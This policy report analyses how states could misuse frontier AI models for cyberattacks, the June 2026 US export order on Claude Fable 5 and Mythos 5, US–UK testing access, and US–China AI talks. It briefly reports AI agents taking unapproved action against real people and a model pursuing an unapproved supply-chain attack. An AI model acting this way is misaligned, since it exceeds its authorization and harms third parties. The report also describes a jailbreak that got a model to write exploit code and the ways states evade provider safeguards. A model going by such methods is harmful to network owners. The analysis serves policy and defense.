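Some of the test conditions favored the models, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was there to respond. The network was smaller than most real ones, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

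The setup error matters less for states than for ordinary criminals, since an intelligence agency often already has some access to its target. The absence of defenders matters more, because a spy usually wants to stay in a network for months, and the test didn't measure whether a model could do that unnoticed.

The $10,000 that RAND assigns to a professional hacker looking for easy targets would pay for about 60 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs. Money will therefore limit few governments, and what they can do will depend mostly on whether they can get a strong model with its safeguards off.

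OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results evidence for that rating.

### What can stop a state from using a model

The company has the most control when it runs the model on its own servers. It can check customers' identities, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what people ask and close accounts. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and lets only approved security specialists use a version that refuses less.

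These measures make misuse slower and riskier, but a determined state can get around each of them. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Monitoring often catches misuse too late, as it did for the organizations the Chinese group had already broken into. A ban can't recover stolen data or delete a finished program, so anyone who saved the tools aimed at Taiwan's air defenses can still use them.

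A user who is banned or refused help can also try another company's model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that influence operators may use different models at different stages of their work. If companies shared information on banned customers, it would be harder to switch between American models but no harder to switch to a foreign one.

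An American company also has far less power over its own government than over an anonymous account holder. The US military already uses Claude, and the government can negotiate terms that an anonymous user can't. So other countries have little reason to expect provider safeguards to restrain the United States.

If the servers are in a third country, control depends on who runs the model. An American company serving its own model from Abu Dhabi can still monitor requests and close accounts, unless local law restricts what it may record or send back to the United States. If a customer rents only the chips and runs its own model, the data center's operator may see little more than how much electricity and network traffic the customer uses. The host state could investigate or shut the customer down, but it may be friendly with the attacker or may have given up its right to inspect the servers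 in a digital embassy agreement. The United States can then threaten to cut off the operator's future chip supply, but that is a slow response to an attack that takes 15 hours.

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove the safeguards, and nobody else can monitor how it uses the model. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview's April version by November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The gap may not hold, since AISI warned that its measurement doesn't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

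*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributes their lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models, so people whom the developers have never checked can now use some closed models too. The centre says none of the exploited weaknesses are new. Installing updates and controlling access would therefore stop many of these attacks, whichever model the attacker uses.

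No provider can restrict how a state uses a model it built itself. Chip controls can hold back the model's development, but they can't restrict only its harmful uses. Hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A country that trains a good programming model will therefore probably get a good hacking model too.

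That leaves defense, the threat of retaliation and agreements between states. Defenses and the threat of retaliation already exist in some form, and both sides have reasons to want agreements. The Five Eyes alliance warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, and China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

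### The UN norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. The General Assembly called on all states to follow them, and UN members reaffirmed them in 2021.

Under the most relevant norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or prevents it from serving the public. Under other norms, states should protect their own critical infrastructure, help other states whose infrastructure is attacked, and not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

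None of the norms mentions AI, but they apply to information and communications technologies in general, and UN members agreed in 2021 that such measures should stay technology-neutral. A government that uses an AI agent to shut down a neighbor's power grid therefore violates the norm just as it would if its officers had entered the commands themselves.

The larger gap is that the norms don't prohibit espionage, so the campaign Anthropic described would probably not violate the infrastructure norm, even if some of its targets were critical infrastructure. That norm doesn't cover fake journalists either, because they don't damage infrastructure. However, international law also forbids coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and some election interference might amount to that.

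AI also makes it harder to judge whether a state acted "intentionally". During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had approved. If a military AI agent attacked a foreign hospital without approval, its government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had never intended the attack. It would be useful for the norms to also make states responsible for keeping their agents within set targets, and for stopping and disclosing any attack that goes further.

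The norm on territory could put the United States in an unusual position, because so many of the world's models run there. Once a company tells Washington that a foreign government is using American servers to attack a third country's power grid, the United States can no longer claim ignorance, and the norm gives it a reason to act. The norms are addressed to states, so the company has no duty under them. They are also not binding, and a victim must first work out who attacked it. In 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on these questions, but it works by consensus, so any major cyber power can block a change it dislikes.

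### Two customers in a dispute

Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country is building a dam, and the downstream country has threatened to stop it. Both are friendly with the United States, and both governments lawfully use the same American model. The model's provider notices that the upstream defense ministry is using it to look for flaws in the control software at the downstream country's power stations. The upstream country's own power stations run the same software, so the work could be preparation for an attack or a sensible security check.

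The provider could keep treating both countries equally. This avoids taking sides and lets each country use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, but it would favor whichever country was more willing to strike first. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to install fixes across a working power grid without causing a blackout. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

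Limiting both countries to defensive use would be hard to enforce, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it. The group that misused Claude said its work was defensive, so the provider would have to rely on something it can check, such as proof that the customer controls the network it wants to test. That could prevent the upstream ministry from using the model to attack the downstream grid directly, but the ministry could still use it to find a flaw in its own copy of the software and have its hackers exploit the flaw by hand. Requiring customers to report every flaw to the software's maker would help, provided that the maker fixed the flaws quickly and both countries installed the fixes.

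The evidence of an attack is not clear enough here to justify cutting off the upstream country. A wrong decision would deprive a friendly government of its best defensive tool during a crisis. The upstream country would also reasonably conclude that the United States had joined the other side. Worse, the downstream country could exploit a policy of cutting off access on unclear evidence by breaking into one of its rival's accounts and making suspicious requests from it.

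If a provider cut off two countries that were using its model against each other, it would do more harm to the country that depended more on the model, even though the decision would look neutral. If hospitals or tax offices also relied on the model, the cutoff would disrupt services that had little to do with the dispute. Either country could switch to an open-weight model within days if it had the chips. The country that had prepared for this would gain an advantage, and the provider would no longer see what either country was doing.

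Warning the downstream country would protect it better than any of these restrictions, because the country could then fix the flaw or disconnect the vulnerable equipment. Anthropic already notifies organizations attacked by its customers. But this warning would reveal one government's confidential work to its opponent, possibly because of a misunderstanding, and the downstream country might respond by attacking the dam. The provider could reduce that risk by describing the flaw without naming the customer. It could also send the same notice to the software's maker and both governments, which would protect both power grids even if the upstream ministry had been innocent.

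The best first response is therefore for the provider to suspend only the account involved, ask the ministry to prove that it is testing its own systems, and send out the technical warning. Both contracts should have restricted customers from the start to systems they can prove they control. Cutting off a whole country should require strong evidence that an attack is under way or has already happened.

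At present the company would make most of these decisions. It sees the requests first, and an attack could be over before a government committee met. But the company's staff would be judging a foreign government's intentions from fragments of text, and the company earns money from both sides. The US government has better intelligence and can force a company to withdraw a model, as it showed in June 2026. But it is hardly neutral either, since it may favor one of the two countries or prefer to keep a flaw secret so that its own agencies can use it. Neither the upstream nor the downstream country would have any formal say.

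A workable division of responsibility would let the company suspend accounts and send technical warnings on its own authority, and leave decisions about whole countries to the government, under criteria it had published in advance. No public American rule appears to settle when a provider must warn a foreign government, or whether Washington can stop it from doing so.

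## The June 2026 export order and Britain's access to American models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two American frontier models, and the models went offline for Americans too. In September the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British government testers until US agencies had tried them, but withdrew the request within weeks. The administration published no rules for either decision.

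### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the general-use version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few cyber defenders in Project Glasswing.

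Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About 24 hours later, according to Rasser, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and from then on Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees.

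Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut them off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Asking users for their nationality would not have solved the problem. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can easily disguise their location and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

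On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a license any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign Glasswing partners. Allied organizations that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software therefore had to wait longer than American ones.

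### Three explanations for one order

Officials gave different reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

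Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies would justify blocking users in those countries, and perhaps stricter identity checks elsewhere, since spies can pose as other customers. A jailbreak would call for a repair. Only the third reason would justify cutting off everyone, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the real aim and that export law was just a convenient tool. That explanation fits what happened, but there is little evidence of what the government intended.

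Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, Chinese intelligence could have had the same help from a Chinese model.

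Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, and neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence is public. But Anthropic's claims are specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and both took part in the review. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order after this change, which suggests that a temporary restriction on code analysis might have been enough until the classifier was ready.

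The order also followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but officials could have answered the accusation more easily by publishing their evidence.

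### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a certain transaction. The department can send one without first publishing a rule, and has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

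Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither establishes that using a model counts as an export.

If a French engineer in Paris sends a prompt to Fable on an American server, the prompt and the answer cross the border, but the model's weights stay on the server. If the engineer moves to Boston, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The main question is then whether Anthropic has "released" any technology by answering.

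The argument that foreign use of Fable is not an export starts with a 2016 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Congress seems to have understood the law the same way, since the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the controls. Even the bureau's November regulation on rented chips requires licenses for shipping the chips, and those shipments are plainly exports.

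One of the government's three possible replies is that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Loveless sets out this case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, reasoning that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That explains why officials might want the power to stop access, but it doesn't show that Congress gave it to them.

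Another reply is that access amounts to a slow release of the technology, because users might distill the model. But the export rules already address a similar risk in ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated more strictly.

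The best reply is that some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and the control list includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working exploit written by Fable might therefore qualify, though a recipe or a poem would not. But this argument only supports blocking dangerous answers, which Fable's classifiers were meant to do. To justify banning every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that the classifiers didn't work.

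Its legal position is stronger for foreign employees who can handle the weights, because the weights are the technology. But Rozenshtein notes that a ban on their access could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and the president's emergency economic powers, which don't extend to "informational materials". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

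Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. The argument against the government is stronger, but that did not keep the models online. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter at any time, and a company that receives one might again comply within hours rather than risk breaking export law while it waits for a judge.

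### What the order taught allies

Citizens of a country that was an American ally, hosted American troops and bought only American chips would still have lost access on June 12. The order even covered British officials. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for non-American staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also attended, as did other AI executives. European leaders had a chance to raise the shutdown with both sides, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the order and that nothing conclusive came out of the meeting. Trump said afterward that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The order stayed in force for almost two more weeks while the company and the US government worked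 out a solution.

RUSI expects the episode to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the models and computing a country relies on. The European Commission had just announced a package to support European AI tools and infrastructure. In Britain, a group including the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what it called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The order probably didn't cause these projects, since projects of this size take much longer than a few days to prepare, but it gave their supporters a very good example to cite.

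Building a frontier model at home is slow and expensive, and most countries would still need foreign chips. An open-weight model is a quicker backup, because a government that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US government decides. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Singapore's national program already builds on Qwen. The order therefore gave other countries a reason to use more Chinese AI, even though Lutnick justified it partly by the threat from Chinese intelligence.

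Rasser makes the same argument about American companies' customers, but American models are still better, and few customers will leave over an 18-day interruption. A hospital or tax office can instead keep an open model ready as a backup, which costs less than switching, and test every few months that its software works with it. Each customer that does this will be easier for a Chinese supplier to win later and less affected by an American threat to withdraw a model.

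### Britain goes to the back of the line

The second episode involved access to a model before its release. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off. Testing a closed model this way requires the developer's cooperation, because an ordinary customer account doesn't allow it. Early access also gives British officials time to warn banks and power companies about new kinds of attack before the model goes on sale.

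In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to let US agencies test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation, "Because they're American companies". The Russian newspaper Kommersant also reported the administration's statement that the United States should check their systems first (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). Trump had also said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models.

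The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The institute's difficulties may therefore have begun before the White House request became public.

Accounts of the request differ. Stan describes a demand for American testers to go first. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph described a request not to share new models with the institute before release. The two could have the same effect. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, provides for voluntary government testing up to 30 days before release. If US agencies went first and used all 30 days, British testers would get the model on the same day as the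 public.

A government has good reason to want the first look at a model that could break into its own networks, but it can share that early access with an ally. The American testers are also the smaller team. CAISI, the federal testing center, has roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. Making the British wait probably meant that new models would get less testing before release, which is bad for American security too.

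On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that British testers would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

The two governments still disagree about who should oversee AI companies. Narayan planned to say in a speech the next day that the companies must improve their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves. Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. His position makes the September request harder to explain on principle, because the White House was telling companies which government could test their models first.

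Most public accounts of the reversal trace back to the Telegraph, and they mention no written agreement. An ally can't plan around an unwritten arrangement. Britain got its access back because it had a minister with the contacts to ask for it and an institute whose work American companies value. A smaller ally might have no such minister or institute.

### The unpublished release framework

Two days after news of the reversal, Conner (2026) was still asking, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, whether American rules prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The article concerns a framework for reviewing new frontier models that agencies had to write under Executive Order 14409. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

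The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the executive order disclaims any mandatory license. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

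Their main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone on June 26, while Fable was still offline. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had agreed to it just after seeing a competitor's model go offline.

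By Sacks's account, the June order came only after Anthropic had refused a request. If refusing a request leads to a ban, the request works much like a licensing requirement. The September episode supports this interpretation, since the companies accepted a restriction on British testing without a public order. Companies often cooperate with governments without needing a license, and OpenAI may have done so because it shared the government's concerns or wanted to protect its defense contracts. The June order makes that explanation less convincing.

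Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorized. That may be right, but courts can rule only on cases that someone brings and pursues. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a 12-day delay, and Legion's case ended when Fable returned. An informal system can last a long time because the companies it affects usually have more to gain from early approval than from winning in court.

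The secrecy makes the system harder to judge. Conner lists three unknowns: which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it limits sharing with other governments. There are good reasons to keep some tests classified, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tests secret but publishing a basic threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

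It is much harder to see why the terms for allies should be secret. If the framework doesn't mention foreign governments, developers can share a model with Britain until the White House asks them not to. If it gives US agencies a head start, British testers need to know whether that means three days or 30. If it bans sharing, the October reversal was an exception for one country, and Japan and France would have to negotiate their own. Allies would plan differently in each case, and disclosing which one applies would give an attacker no useful technical information.

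Secrecy also leaves room for favoritism at home. Conner gives the example of a government that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules on who counts as a "trusted partner", outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

### Rasser's review agency

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology competition, wants Congress to replace these improvised decisions with an AI security review agency. CAISI would provide its technical staff. Developers would submit frontier models for a 30-day review before release. Outside experts would check the results, and the agency would publish its findings. For an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to examine the claim and could then order a temporary restriction.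 The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

The agency would also have more choices than approving a model or shutting it off:

| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for misuse | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability with weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
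| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

This process would probably have kept Fable online in June. The agency would have received Amazon's report, tried the technique on Fable and on other models already on sale, and presumably found what Anthropic found. That would have put the flaw in the first row. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which could speed up such decisions. It would rate a jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two.

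The process would work less well against a serious jailbreak, because three days is a long time to leave one open when a model can take over a company's network in 15 hours. The agency should be able to block a particular function immediately while it investigates, with the order expiring after 72 hours unless the evidence supports it. The agency would also have a generous 30 days to justify a restriction, which is longer than the June shutdown lasted. It should have to explain a full withdrawal in writing within a few days.

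### Capture and politics

Rasser argues that the present system is already open to capture, in reply to the usual objection that such an agency would end up serving either the industry or the president. In June, Amazon took private claims about a product of its competitor Anthropic to a cabinet secretary, and the government acted on them without publishing any independent check. Amazon's motives were mixed, since it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. But a process that leaves outsiders guessing at a company's motives is bad even if the company acted honestly.

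Rasser would protect the agency from industry by having Congress fund it directly instead of charging developers, limiting staff moves between the agency and the companies, and accrediting several competing evaluators. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover who chooses the evaluator. If developers can choose, they will tend to pick a lenient one, so the agency should assign evaluators itself. It would also need its own computers and experts. After the June order, Anthropic promised to provide staff and a large amount of computing power to the government for testing. This would be very useful to a small center like CAISI, but would also make it depend on a company whose products it has to judge.

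Rasser suggests giving CAISI $100 million a year, several times what it has now. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that without enough staff, a mandatory review could become a formality under a proposal that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Requiring developers to wait until the agency finishes would protect the public better, but it would let a slow or hostile agency block a release without ever making a decision.

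Political interference is harder to prevent. Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, but these offer little protection if the president can fire them. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a legal protection against dismissal for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Written findings and court review are therefore likely to be better safeguards. A judge who can read the evidence for an order can reject the order when that evidence is weak, even if the president has replaced the official who signed it. Court review works least well in emergencies, when the evidence is often classified and most of the damage can occur during a delay of a few days.

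Critics could also argue that Congress would give a hostile president a lawful way to do what is now legally doubtful. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory review, warns that politicized decisions could let more dangerous models reach the market. These risks are serious, but legal doubts didn't keep Fable online for a single day in June, and the informal pressure on OpenAI never reached a court. A statute with published criteria, short deadlines and a right to sue would give companies more protection than they have now.

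That protection would disappear if an administration could bypass the agency. Congress would have to make the new process the only way to restrict access to a hosted model on security grounds. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter when it didn't like the agency's answer. Rasser's plan doesn't mention such a rule.

### Would allies accept its decisions?

Rasser also wants the agency and allied governments to recognize each other's reviews, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the same tests in every country. This could start with an existing network of ten governments that cooperate on measuring and testing AI. India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan would join later. Members would first recognize one another's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and eventually align their export controls.

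The first two steps seem to be in the wrong order. A government can't sensibly accept a foreign test result until it knows what the testers tried and what counted as a pass. Joint testing by a few countries would be a better start. CAISI and AISI could examine the same model at the same time, compare their results and publish the parts that aren't sensitive. Other governments could then decide whether to trust the method.

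Rasser argues that a credible American review would give allies visibility into systems they already depend on, because most of their own institutes lack the access, computing and security-cleared staff to review them. That is true of many countries, but Britain already has a bigger testing program than the United States. If it had to accept American certificates without seeing the models, it would be worse off than it was before September. For Britain, the agreement would have to guarantee early access to the models as well as recognition.

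A guarantee of early access would not have helped the allied companies that lost Fable in June. To protect such companies, the agreement would need to cover withdrawals as well as tests. The United States could promise to restrict a dangerous function before restricting a whole model, to base restrictions on who users are and what they do rather than treating all foreigners alike, and to give allied governments notice when an emergency allows it. It could also let hospitals, utilities and other vital services keep limited access while they switch to a backup. An American president could still break these promises, but would have to do so openly and explain why.

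Allied testers could also make testing less vulnerable to political pressure, because a president has much less power over British officials than over the leaders of an American agency. If both institutes had tested Fable's safeguards and published their findings, there would have been an independent check from the start on the claim that one jailbreak had made the model a cyber weapon. British testers can make mistakes, and their government has its own interests, but Washington would find it harder to silence them as long as they had the model. The September request would have removed that check, so Congress should write allied access into the statute instead of leaving it to the White House.

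## The US–China AI dialogue and multilateral declarations

American rules on who may use American models can't limit what China does with its own models, and they don't restrain the US government. Limiting either government requires international agreements. The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. That November, a small group of countries and companies signed a declaration in Paris, and the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework.

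### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts had little in common. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

The delegations also had different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link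 the failure in Geneva to the makeup of the delegations and call for each side to send both senior officials and technical experts.

There was no second round, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest limit either has accepted on its own use of AI. It was easy to accept, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. The statement still allows both countries to use AI to detect missiles or recommend targets, and it provides no way to verify compliance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

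### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterward, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

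Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to halt the spread of powerful models to "non-state actors", meaning criminals, terrorists and other groups outside any government. That aim suited Washington because China would have to make most of the changes. Such groups can get a model most easily when its developer publishes the weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Sun's university, later observed that Beijing had not publicly set out clear objectives, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

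Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led those negotiations. Including AI in trade negotiations gives the AI talks high-level attention and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. Trade negotiators also do not normally know how to test a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

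### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items.

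The two texts match almost word for word on AI. In both, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promise another exchange, and provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while Beijing expected it "in" November.

The more noticeable difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This could matter because a channel for "super intelligence incidents" might cover only the most powerful systems, while one for "AI incidents" could cover a faulty chatbot.

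Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording does not include that threshold. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements two months later still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

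The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an AI failure in a weapon would presumably be relevant to both.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the next Trump–Xi summit, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

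The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention testing methods or the alert channel.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, named the participants or published a result. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. There was no public sign by early December that the incident channel was working.

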